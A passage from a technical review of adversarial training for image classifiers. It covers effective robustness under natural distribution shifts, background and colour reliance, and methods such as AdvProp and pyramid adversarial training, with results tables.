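| PER | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| NES | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| UHH | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| HSN | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| NBP | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SSW | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| SNE | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

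The only drop was 0.01, for one network on one test set. Heinrich and colleagues chose the perturbation budget using an eighth set of field recordings, so the seven test sets did not influence it. The standard and adversarially trained networks had the same ordinary augmentation, which makes this comparison stronger than many of those on corrupted images.

It is less clear which part of the training produced the gains. The method was a version of TRADES that used one-step attacks and also made adversarial changes to the network's weights. These weight changes can improve generalisation by themselves, and no experiment tested them alone. Attacking the network's internal features instead of its output gave smaller gains, with means of 0.39 and 0.41, so the choice of attack matters at least somewhat.

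The benefit apparently did not depend on strong adversarial robustness. Adversarial training used a perturbation budget of 0.1 on spectrograms rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, but an iterated attack on the output with half that budget cut every network's performance by more than 99%.

Heinrich and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps most when the shift is large. Across the seven test sets, the rank correlation between the estimated size of the shift and the gain was 0.43 for attacks on the output and 0.75 for attacks on internal features. With only seven sets, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. The type of shift may matter at least as much as its size. Field recordings contain a lot of background noise, and adversarial training protects image classifiers better against noise than against any other corruption. The largest gains were on PER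 and SSW, and PER is known for heavy noise and overlapping calls.

### Larger and more varied training data

Of the interventions Taori and colleagues tested, only training on more data improved effective robustness under several natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, networks trained on more data reached up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, compared with 22.7 for the best adversarially trained network. Extra data also usually raises clean accuracy, so little of the effective robustness it brings is needed to offset a loss in clean accuracy.

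Training on more data does not reliably increase effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google had −0.2 points. Cutting the standard ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size, or reducing the number of classes, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. More images of the same kind therefore seem to help only by raising clean accuracy.

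Extra data has much the same effect on adversarially trained networks. Li and colleagues compared three versions of a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on shifted images was 67.0% without extra training images, 70.7% with generated images and 73.2% with additional real ones. Clean accuracy rose by almost as much, from 85.3% to 91.1%, while effective robustness rose by less than a percentage point.

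Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied much larger datasets. They compared 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their tests included ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C, random perturbations and images partly covered by geometric patterns or other objects. They call all of these attacks, but none uses the network's gradient. The measure was the share of correctly classified images that a network gets wrong after the change. (For ImageNet-R they had to estimate it, because a painting has no unaltered original.) The average over all the tests followed the line

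failure rate = 55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

Ten times as much training data is associated with a failure rate about 3 percentage points lower. The trend line falls from about 36% at 1.2 million images to about 23% at 22 billion. Ten times as many parameters is associated with a fall of 13 points, but the larger networks also tended to have more training data, so these simple trends do not fully separate the two effects.

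How the training images were selected also mattered. DINOv2, a family of networks trained without labels on carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3% for its largest member. Networks trained on about 155 times as many images from the web came close but did not beat it. Several networks trained on large collections of captioned web images did worse than expected from the trend, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poorer quality of those collections.

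## Does adversarial training make classifiers rely less on misleading cues such as backgrounds?

Adversarial training usually does not make classifiers rely less on misleading cues such as backgrounds. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks tend to rely more on backgrounds than standard networks do, and the results for ℓ∞ attacks are mixed. A small attack can barely change a background, so adversarial training does not penalise a network for using it and sometimes favours using it more.

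### Why researchers expected the opposite

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) describes the usual argument that adversarial training should stop networks from depending on spurious patterns, because adversarial examples succeed by manipulating those patterns.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*, applied this idea to chest X-rays. A network trained to detect COVID-19 may use tags near the image border, or traces of a particular scanner, instead of signs of disease. They reasoned that such cues resemble adversarial changes, because neither interferes with how a person reads the X-ray, so adversarial training should remove the network's reliance on both. A standard ResNet-18 had an AUC of 0.82 on unseen X-rays from the collection it was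 trained on and 0.75 on an external set. With adversarial training, the AUC fell to 0.76 on the first set and rose to 0.81 on the second.

This is weak evidence that the adversarially trained network relied on the lungs. Li, Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that the external set is easier because its negative cases are healthy people, whereas some in the training collection may have other lung diseases. The external positives also came from public online sources and the negatives from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the sources would help a network tell positives from negatives. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the adversarially trained network still highlighted some irrelevant areas.

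The general argument assumes that spurious features are fragile. But robust and core are separate properties, and all four combinations exist:

| | Core | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The outline of a cow | The green field behind the cow |
| Non-robust | A faint texture in diseased lung tissue | A faint checkerboard left by one forgery method |

Adversarial training discourages classifiers from relying on faint cues. This helped forgery detectors because many of their shortcuts were faint. Backgrounds, however, are not faint, and standard networks use them heavily. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that a suitably chosen background could make a network misclassify 87.5% of images.

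### Why an attack can reward a spurious feature

Moayeri and colleagues worked out the effect for linear regression, where a model predicts a number Y as a weighted sum of features X with weights θ. If an attacker changes the features by δ, the prediction changes by ⟨δ, θ⟩, the sum of each change times its weight. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can move every feature by ε in the harmful direction, which shifts the prediction by ε times the sum of the absolute weights (their ℓ1 norm). With an ℓ2 budget, the most harmful change is parallel to θ, and it shifts the prediction by ε times the Euclidean length of θ. The attacker can always choose the sign that adds to the existing error, so for any ℓp budget

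max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² = ( |Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q )², with 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm on the right, ‖θ‖_q, is called the dual norm of the attacker's norm. For Gaussian features and noise, averaging over the data gives

L(θ) = (1 − 2/π) · σ² + ( √(2/π) · σ + ε‖θ‖_q )²

where σ² is the mean squared error on unattacked data. Adversarial training therefore looks for weights that give a small error and also have a small dual norm. A spurious feature can reduce the norm even if it adds no information about Y.

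Suppose that Y = X₁, where X₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, and that X₂ is a spurious feature that equals X₁ in the training data. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict Y perfectly, so σ is zero and the adversarial loss is (ε‖θ‖_q)². Splitting the weight equally between the two features, instead of putting it all on X₁, reduces the ℓ2 norm from 1 to √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71, which halves the loss under an ℓ2 attack. The ℓ1 norm is 1 in both cases, so training against an ℓ∞ attack doesn't favour using X₂.

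The result changes if the spurious copy, X₂, is on a larger scale. If X₂ = 3X₁, a weight of ⅓ on X₂ alone predicts Y perfectly, and the ℓ1 norm falls from 1 to 0.33. Training against ℓ∞ attacks then puts all the weight on X₂. The ℓ2 norm is smallest with weights of 0.1 on X₁ and 0.3 on X₂, so X₂ supplies 90% of the prediction.

The last column of the table shows the mean squared error if the correlation reverses in new data, so that X₂ has the opposite sign.

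| Copy in training | Weights on X₁ and X₂ | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ = X₁ | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₂ = X₁ | ½ and ½ | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ = 3X₁ | 0 and ⅓ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4 |
| X₂ = 3X₁ | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 3.24 |

A model that ignores its input and always predicts 0 has an error of 1. After the reversal, the equally split weights cancel out and give this same error, while the weights chosen for the larger copy give a much larger one.

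If the spurious feature is an exact copy of X₁, all perfect solutions have the same standard loss. If the copy has added noise with standard deviation 0.1, the best standard model uses X₁ alone. Under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.5, however, the adversarial loss is 0.25 for X₁ alone and 0.16 for equal weights on both features, so adversarial training still favours using the spurious feature. Under an ℓ∞ attack of the same size, the losses are 0.25 and 0.29, so using X₁ alone is better.

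Moayeri and colleagues also explain the result as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model uses only core features, an ℓ2 attacker uses its whole budget to change them and leaves the spurious features untouched, which makes the spurious features more useful to the model. If the model uses both kinds, the attacker has to split the budget between them. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature at once without weakening its attack on any of them, so using more features helps the model only if they are on a larger scale.

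They confirmed this in simulations with two core features and three spurious ones. As the attack budget grew, training against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks put a larger share of the squared weights on the spurious features. Training against ℓ∞ attacks did so only after they scaled up the spurious features. When they disturbed the spurious correlations, models that used all five features consistently lost more accuracy than models limited to the core ones.

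The paper acknowledges two limits of its theory. The theory treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, as with an animal and the field behind it, but an object's colour can be spurious while covering the same pixels as its shape. It also describes the best weights for unlimited data, not what a network learns from a finite training set.

### Tests on ImageNet networks

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 publicly available networks trained adversarially on ImageNet. These were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, with each architecture trained at five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

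They first compared two kinds of shift, using ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. The corruptions in ImageNet-C degrade the object and the background together, so the usual background remains a valid clue. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual places, positions and views. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was roughly the same fraction of clean accuracy for all the networks, but on ObjectNet the fraction was lower for the adversarially trained ones. They concluded that adversarial training does extra harm only when a shift breaks spurious correlations.

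Dividing by clean accuracy does not fully correct for these networks' weaker performance, though. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, a network with 76% clean accuracy keeps 84% of it on the new photographs, while one with 56% keeps only 75%. Less accurate networks therefore normally keep a smaller fraction, however they were trained. The ImageNet-C results also cover only noise, blur and digital corruptions such as JPEG compression, and leave out weather corruptions such as fog, where adversarial training causes some of its largest drops in performance.

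A more direct test of background use adds noise to the object alone, then to the background alone, and compares the losses in accuracy. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes* (2022) found that adversarially trained ResNets were much less sensitive to the object, relative to the background, than standard ones, a result it called somewhat surprising. The perturbation budget made little difference in that study, but Moayeri and colleagues later found that relative sensitivity to the object fell as the ℓ2 budget rose. They used RIVAL10, which groups 20 ImageNet classes into ten, and Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the core regions of images from all 1,000 classes.

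ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes and includes two test sets that place each object on a new background. The background comes from another image of the same class in the first set and from an image of a random class in the second. The background gap is the drop in accuracy from the first set to the second. A standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy between the two sets, while one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

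The last test used Waterbirds, a dataset that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed, trained a new final layer on the full training set, and compared accuracy on birds with their usual background and birds with an unusual one.

| Test | Ten ℓ2-trained networks | Ten ℓ∞-trained networks |
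|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10, relative sensitivity to the object | Falls as the budget rises | Falls |
| Salient ImageNet-1M, relative sensitivity to core regions | Falls as the budget rises | No such fall |
| ImageNet-9, larger background gap than the standard network | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, larger gap than the standard network | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The evidence for ℓ2 training is consistent. For ℓ∞ training, five or six networks out of ten is close to what we would expect if the training had no effect on average. Since the gaps mostly grew with the budget, the exceptions were probably the networks with the smallest budgets. Moayeri and colleagues relate the difference between RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M to the scale of the spurious features. Many of the 1,000 classes in Salient ImageNet-1M have similar backgrounds, so a small change may be enough to make one class's background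 look like another's. RIVAL10 has only ten very different classes, so this takes a larger change. Their explanation fits the linear theory, but they did not measure the scale of the backgrounds directly.

Lower clean accuracy could explain part of the effect here too. The ResNet-50 with the ℓ2 budget of 5 has a clean accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for the standard one, and *Noise or Signal* found that more advanced classifiers cope better with changed backgrounds. A standard network with equally low accuracy would have been a useful control. But lower accuracy is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the ℓ2 networks with a budget of 0.25 also had larger gaps on Waterbirds than the standard ones, despite being only about 2 points less accurate on clean images. Adversarial training may also discard fine details that distinguish the birds, which would widen the gap even if the features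 carried no more information about the background than before.

Five networks with other architectures, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, followed the same pattern, and in a WideResNet-50 an ℓ2 budget of 5 made the background gap on ImageNet-9 50% larger. But some WideResNets trained against ℓ∞ attacks had smaller gaps than the standard network. The linear theory does not explain these smaller gaps, because its best standard model never uses spurious features, so adversarial training cannot reduce its reliance on them.

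Alhamoud and colleagues found a large drop in accuracy on wildlife photographs from unseen locations. Greater reliance on backgrounds may also have contributed to this drop, since each automatic camera keeps photographing the same scene. However, accuracy at familiar locations fell by almost as much.

### Colour as a robust cue

A spurious cue can also make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues showed this by tinting CIFAR-10 images, adding 0.25 to every value in one colour channel. In the strongest version, 95% of the images in five of the classes had a red tint, and 95% of those in the other five had a green one. They trained ResNet-18s on these images with standard training and tested them on images tinted in the same proportions.

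Accuracy rose as the tint became more reliable, and the gain was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. This is probably because a shift of 0.25 is about 64/255, eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, so the attacker cannot remove it. The tint is robust in the same way as the strong feature in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, even though it has nothing to do with what the object is. Changing the brightness of the images instead gave a similar result. When ImageNet-9 backgrounds matched the classes, adversarially trained networks also usually gained more accuracy under attack than on clean images.

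In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) found that adversarially trained networks use colour cues on ordinary images. They replaced every pixel in each test image with the image's average colour, which removes all shape and texture. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, a standard ResNet-18 classified 8.0% of these plain squares correctly, while a network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 classified 16.7% correctly. A robust network can benefit from using average colour because it is extremely hard to attack. Spreading a change of ℓ2 length 0.5 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by only about 2/255.

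They also drew a plain coloured border around each image. A border five pixels wide covers less than 9% of an ImageNet picture, but it reduced accuracy more than twice as much in adversarially trained networks as in standard ones. This is better evidence of a practical weakness than the plain squares, because the border leaves most of the object visible. It also fits the increase in colour detectors that Chen and colleagues found inside GoogLeNet.

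### When ℓ∞ attacks can reduce reliance on a spurious feature

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for conditions under which adversarial changes help. In the simplest version of their model, the label y is +1 or −1 and there are two features:

z₁ ~ N(μ₁y, 1)

z₂ ~ N(μ₂y, 1) with probability ζ, and N(−μ₂y, 1) otherwise

The first feature is core and the second is spurious. The strength of the correlation is ζ, so ζ = 0.95 means the spurious feature indicates the right class in 95% of the training data. The separability of a feature, m, measures how far apart its two clusters are. Here m = μ², and in general m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance within a cluster. When m = 1, 84% of inputs fall on the correct side of the midpoint between the clusters, and when m = 4, 97.7% do.

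Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes as the classifier does, so Wang, Pan and Wang used a two-stage substitute. They fitted a linear classifier to the clean data, moved every training point against that classifier by a fixed amount, and fitted a second classifier to the moved points. They then compared the two classifiers' accuracy on balanced data, where the spurious feature matches the label only half the time.

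The effect of an ℓ∞ attack is easiest to see in a classifier that weights each feature by its average signal divided by its variance. The average signal is μ₁ for the core feature and (2ζ − 1)μ₂ for the spurious one. The attack subtracts ε from both and leaves the variances unchanged. The weaker signal therefore loses a larger fraction of its strength. With ε = 0.1, the ratio of the spurious signal to the core signal changes as follows:

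| μ₁ | μ₂ | ζ | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.80 | 1.89 |

These cases match the conditions that Wang, Pan and Wang identified. When the correlation is moderate, training with ℓ∞ attacks reduces reliance on the spurious feature across a wide range of separabilities. When the correlation is strong, this training helps only if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one, and does harm if the core feature is harder to separate.

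An ℓ2 attack has a different effect because it perturbs each feature in proportion to the classifier's weight on it. The spurious feature sometimes points the wrong way, which increases its variance and makes its weight small relative to its average signal, so the attack weakens it by a smaller fraction than the core feature. In the first case in the table, an ℓ2 attack of length 0.14 raises the ratio from 0.20 to 0.22. Wang, Pan and Wang likewise found no reliable benefit from ℓ2 attacks. A few of their simulations showed gains, but neighbouring settings did not, and they attribute these gains to noise.

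In their model, unlike that of Moayeri and colleagues, the core feature is noisy, so even the best standard classifier uses the spurious feature to some extent, and adversarial training can reduce that use. This difference may explain the WideResNets with smaller background gaps. Real networks probably also rely on noisy core features, because no cue in a photograph is perfectly reliable.

However, all their experiments used synthetic data with two features and a linear classifier. Full adversarial training gave the same pattern as the two-stage version. The theoretical results use a budget of only 0.01, so they are more informative about the direction of the effect than about its size. It is also hard to tell which condition applies to photographs, because the separability of a real background or object is difficult to measure.

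### Recent tests on photographs

Direct tests on real images have been scarce since 2022. *Corner Cases* (2025) still cites Moayeri and colleagues' finding as established, without retesting it. It also cites work on ImageNet suggesting that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on the training method.

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, repeated the mislabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on Waterbirds, without adversarial training. They chose the new classes at random, so a network could learn only from the changes to the images and not from the visible bird or background.

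They compared ordinary attacks with "plausible" changes, which must also make the image more typical of the new class and alter few pixels. Worst-group accuracy is the network's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. The figures are in per cent.

| Training images | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with true labels | 87.6 | 65.0 |
| ℓ2 attacks, with new labels | 86.1 | 56.6 |
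| ℓ∞ attacks, with new labels | 86.0 | 61.7 |
| Plausible changes, with new labels | 86.5 | 76.1 |

On a second set, where big dogs are usually outdoors and small dogs indoors, worst-group accuracy was 65.6% with unaltered images and about 57% with either kind of attack. The fragile patterns in adversarial changes therefore carry information about backgrounds as well as animals. This is expected, because the attacked network used backgrounds and the attack changes whatever that network responds to. Removing non-robust features will thus remove some spurious information, even if the remaining robust features include the background itself.

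Training on the plausible changes raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 11 points over standard training, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Sadiku and colleagues report an improvement over standard training only on this dataset, and they tested only a ResNet-50. Still, the difference between the last two rows of the table suggests that the type of change matters a lot. A plausible change must make the image resemble real members of the new class, which apparently directs more of the change to the bird, whereas an ordinary attack only has to raise the network's error.

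## Can adversarial images be used as extra training data without losing ordinary accuracy?

Adversarial images can serve as extra training data without lowering clean accuracy, and in large networks they often raise it slightly. Accuracy on corrupted images and new styles usually rises by more. The methods that achieve this use weak or carefully structured attacks, and most also train on the clean images. They require a lot of extra computation. With strong data augmentation, the gain in clean accuracy can shrink to a few tenths of a percentage point.

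### AdvProp and separate normalisation statistics

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, set out to improve accuracy, not security. Their method, AdvProp (adversarial propagation), adds the loss on adversarial images to the loss on clean ones:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Goodfellow and colleagues had used a similar mixture, which helped on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, earlier attempts had lowered clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues suspected that the harm came from batch normalisation, a step in most convolutional networks that rescales each feature z by its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch of images:

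z′ = (z − μ) / σ

Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, but mean 2 and variance 1 on adversarial ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2. Batch normalisation then gives the clean images a mean of −0.71 and a variance of 0.5, instead of 0 and 1, so the shared statistics fit neither group.

AdvProp therefore has two sets of normalisation layers, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for adversarial ones. Both kinds of image share all the other layers. At each training step, the program creates adversarial images by attacking the clean batch, using the network with its auxiliary layers. It then passes the clean images through the main layers and the adversarial images through the auxiliary ones, adds the two losses, and updates the parameters. The auxiliary layers are not needed after training, so classifying an image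 takes no more computation than usual.

The table gives results for EfficientNet-B7, then the largest network in its family. All three versions used AutoAugment. Stylized-ImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs with textures replaced by those of paintings.

| Test | Standard training | Clean and adversarial images, shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
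| ImageNet-C, mean corruption error (lower is better) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

AdvProp gained 0.7 points on ImageNet, 6.5 on ImageNet-C, 7.0 on ImageNet-A and 4.8 on Stylized-ImageNet. Some of this would come with any rise in clean accuracy. Between the standard EfficientNet-B5 and B7, clean accuracy rises by 0.8 points and ImageNet-A accuracy by 8.3. At that rate, a 0.7-point rise in clean accuracy would bring about 7 points on ImageNet-A, which accounts for AdvProp's whole gain. The same calculation gives only about 2.5 points on ImageNet-C and 0.9 on Stylized-ImageNet, so AdvProp seems to add effective robustness to corruptions and changes of texture.

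### Model size and attack strength

Larger networks benefit more from AdvProp and tolerate stronger attacks. The table gives clean ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, for four sizes of EfficientNet.

| Training | B0 | B3 | B5 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.3 | 81.7 | 83.7 | 84.5 |
| AdvProp, budget 1/255 | 77.6 | 81.8 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| AdvProp, budget 4/255 | 77.1 | 81.8 | 84.3 | 85.2 |

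The smallest network did slightly worse with the larger budget than with standard training. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples. Their headline results use the best of four budgets for each network, apparently chosen on the same test images, so the small networks' gains of 0.1 to 0.3 points may partly reflect that choice. The gain for B7 is more reliable, since even its worst budget added 0.5 points.

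Separate statistics also matter less in larger networks. When Xie and colleagues classified clean images with the auxiliary layers instead of the main ones, accuracy fell by 3.4 points for B0 but only 1.9 for B7. This suggests that the larger network represents clean and adversarial images more similarly. Consistent with this, training on both kinds of image without separate statistics lowered B0's clean accuracy by about a point but raised B7's by 0.6.

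The training method matters as well as model size. In ResNets, mixing clean and adversarial images with shared statistics lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points for ResNet-50 and by 1.4 points even for the much larger ResNet-200. AdvProp raised it by 0.4 and 0.8 points, respectively.

### Would a small budget do as well?

Kireev and colleagues object that ordinary adversarial training with a small budget performs about as well as AdvProp on corrupted images, without special normalisation layers. On CIFAR-10-C, AdvProp reached 82.9% accuracy, about the same as small-budget ℓ∞ training and slightly below ℓ2 training. But its accuracy on clean images was 94.7%, more than a percentage point higher than either and close to that of standard training.

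The objection is weaker on ImageNet. Mao, Chen and colleagues (*Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, 2022) report results for 14 publicly available ResNet-50s trained only on adversarial images, with perturbation budgets from tiny to large, and separately for a ResNet-50 trained with AdvProp. The best of the 14 on ImageNet-C had a mean corruption error of 75.3 and a clean accuracy of 75.7%. AdvProp had an error of 70.5 and an accuracy of 77.6%, while standard training had an error of 76.7 and an accuracy of 76.1%. The 14 networks came from a different project, so training settings may explain part of the gap with AdvProp, but the gap is probably too large for that to be the only cause.

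### Reducing the cost

AdvProp with a five-step attack takes about seven times as much computation as standard training. Each image needs five passes through the network to construct the attack, one to train on the clean version and one to train on the adversarial version. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) reduced this to the same amount as standard training.

They attack only a fifth of the images, use a single step, and train on the other four fifths unaltered. If N is the number of training images, p the share attacked and K the number of attack steps, one pass through the data costs

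(1 − p)N + p(K + 1)N = (1 + pK)N

With p = 0.2 and K = 1, this is 1.2N, so they cut the number of passes through the data from 105 to 87. They also use the attack's gradient calculation to update the network's parameters. The attacked images then count twice, so each of their two contributions gets half the usual weight.

The results below are for ResNet-50. The ImageNet-C figures look like plain average error rates, since a standard ResNet-50 usually has a mean corruption error of about 76.7.

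| Training | Relative cost | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 76.2% | 58.5% | 36.3% |
| AdvProp, five steps | 7 | 77.0% | 52.0% | 42.3% |
| AdvProp, one step | 3 | 77.5% | 54.3% | 39.5% |
| AdvProp, five steps, shortened | 1 | 66.8% | 66.2% | 31.7% |
| AdvProp, one step, shortened | 1 | 73.9% | 59.6% | 36.5% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5% | 56.4% | 38.2% |

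Simply shortening AdvProp to use the same compute as standard training gives a worse classifier than standard training. Fast AdvProp avoids this, but keeps only about a third of full AdvProp's gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Ordinary augmentation can do better. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reached 53.4% error on ImageNet-C and 41.0% accuracy on ImageNet-R, though with a longer training schedule. Adding Fast AdvProp to Mixup improved these results by 1.2 and 0.7 points without extra compute.

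### Perturbations at several scales

Vision transformers normalise each image separately, so they have no batch statistics to split. When Mao and colleagues tried AdvProp on ViT-B/16, a medium-sized transformer, clean accuracy fell from 79.9% to 79.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 4 points.

Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the attack instead. A large, unrestricted change to individual pixels can destroy the object in an image, but a large change in brightness leaves it recognisable. Their attack combines a coarse change, a medium one and a fine one:

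x′ = x + 20 · δ₃₂ + 10 · δ₁₆ + δ₁

In δ₃₂, all pixels in each 32-by-32 square have the same value in a given colour channel. The squares in δ₁₆ are 16 pixels wide, and δ₁ can differ at every pixel. Each δ has an ℓ∞ limit of 6/255. The attack can therefore shift a large square by up to 120/255, but can add pixel-level detail of only 6/255. A final step clips the image to the valid range of pixel values.

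They found that when attacks raised the loss on the true label, the network learned to predict that label from the perturbation itself. Their attack therefore pushes each image towards a random label.

The method also uses matched dropout, which switches off the same units for a clean image and its adversarial version. Earlier adversarial training normally applied dropout only to the clean images, so they trained random parts of the network while adversarial images trained all of it. Herrmann and colleagues apply the same matching to stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole layers.

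The table gives results for ViT-B/16 models, all trained with the same ordinary augmentation. The figures are percentage accuracies, except for ImageNet-C, where they are mean corruption errors.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9 | 67.5 | 29.3 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 |
| Random changes at three scales | 80.1 | 67.8 | 29.4 | 19.2 | 52.5 | 39.8 | 30.3 |
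| Pixel attack, matched dropout | 80.4 | 68.8 | 30.1 | 19.2 | 47.7 | 45.4 | 34.4 |
| Pyramid attack, matched dropout | 81.7 | 70.8 | 32.9 | 23.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 36.8 |
| Pyramid attack, no dropout on adversarial images | 79.4 | 67.4 | 29.7 | 14.1 | 54.7 | 52.3 | 40.3 |

The full method improved accuracy on photographs from new sources, which plain adversarial training did not. It gained 3.3 points on ImageNet-V2, more than the roughly 2 points that Recht and colleagues' fitted line predicts from the rise in clean accuracy alone. Random changes at the same scales helped little, so the improvement evidently depends on the changes being adversarial.

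Matched dropout prevented a loss of clean accuracy, but it also reduced the gain on new styles. Without it, accuracy on ImageNet-R was another 4.6 points higher, and clean accuracy was half a point lower than with standard training. Someone who only needed to classify paintings and sketches would be better off with the unmatched version.

The benefit of using several scales depends on the architecture. For a ResNet-50 with separate normalisation statistics, training with the pyramid attack gave 77.5% clean accuracy and training with the pixel attack gave 77.4%, compared with 76.7% for standard training. For MLP-Mixer, a network built from fully connected layers, training with the pixel attack lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points, while training with the pyramid attack raised it by 1.0.

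### Changing visual words

Mao and colleagues took their idea from language models, where adversarial training often improves ordinary accuracy. They suggested that this is because text is discrete. Changing a word or adding a typo produces text that a person might write, whereas adversarial pixel noise rarely occurs in photographs.

Discrete adversarial training uses VQGAN, a network that compresses an image into a grid of codes and then reconstructs the image from them. A 224-by-224 image becomes 784 codes, each chosen from a fixed vocabulary of 16,384. The method reconstructs the training image, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss on the reconstruction, and adds a small multiple of that gradient to the original image. It then passes the altered image through VQGAN again, and the classifier trains on the result. The added gradient changes about 3.8% of the codes, or roughly 30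 per image.

The method sets no limit on how much a pixel can change, so its images are adversarial examples only in a looser sense. Unlike AdvProp, it trains only on altered images. This apparently does little harm because the altered images stay close to real ones.

To measure how much the adversary contributes, Mao and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on reconstructions without any attack and on reconstructions with 3.8% of the codes replaced at random.

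| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-V2 accuracy | ImageNet-C, mean corruption error | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 63.2% | 76.7 | 36.2% |
| Reconstructed | 76.4% | 64.7% | 76.3 | 38.4% |
| Reconstructed, random codes replaced | 76.5% | 64.8% | 74.7 | 40.2% |
| Reconstructed, codes changed by the attack | 76.5% | 65.0% | 74.2 | 41.9% |

Most of the improvement does not require an adversary. Random replacement achieved 4.0 of the 5.7 points gained on ImageNet-R and nearly all of the gain on ImageNet-V2. The usual trade-off returned when a stronger attack changed 13% of the codes, and clean accuracy fell to 74.3%.

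The gains were larger for ViT-B/16. With the same augmentation, discrete adversarial training raised accuracy from 79.9% to 81.5% on clean images, from 67.9% to 70.8% on ImageNet-V2, and from 39.5% to 47.3% on ImageNet-R. Mean corruption error fell from 54.5 to 44.7. These results are close to those of pyramid training, but required about 3.5 times the compute of standard training instead of 7 times.

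### Changing a generator's settings

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, attacked the inputs of StyleGAN, an image generator, rather than the pixels of its images. StyleGAN's style variables control features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, and its noise variables control fine detail. The attack adjusts these variables until the classifier makes a mistake, and the method discards any image that needs more than ten steps. The classifier then trains on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

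The changes can be large, so the label might no longer be correct. Poursaeed and colleagues asked three people to label each image in a sample of 4,800. The majority agreed with the intended label for 98.7% of the images with altered styles and 99.7% of those with altered noise.

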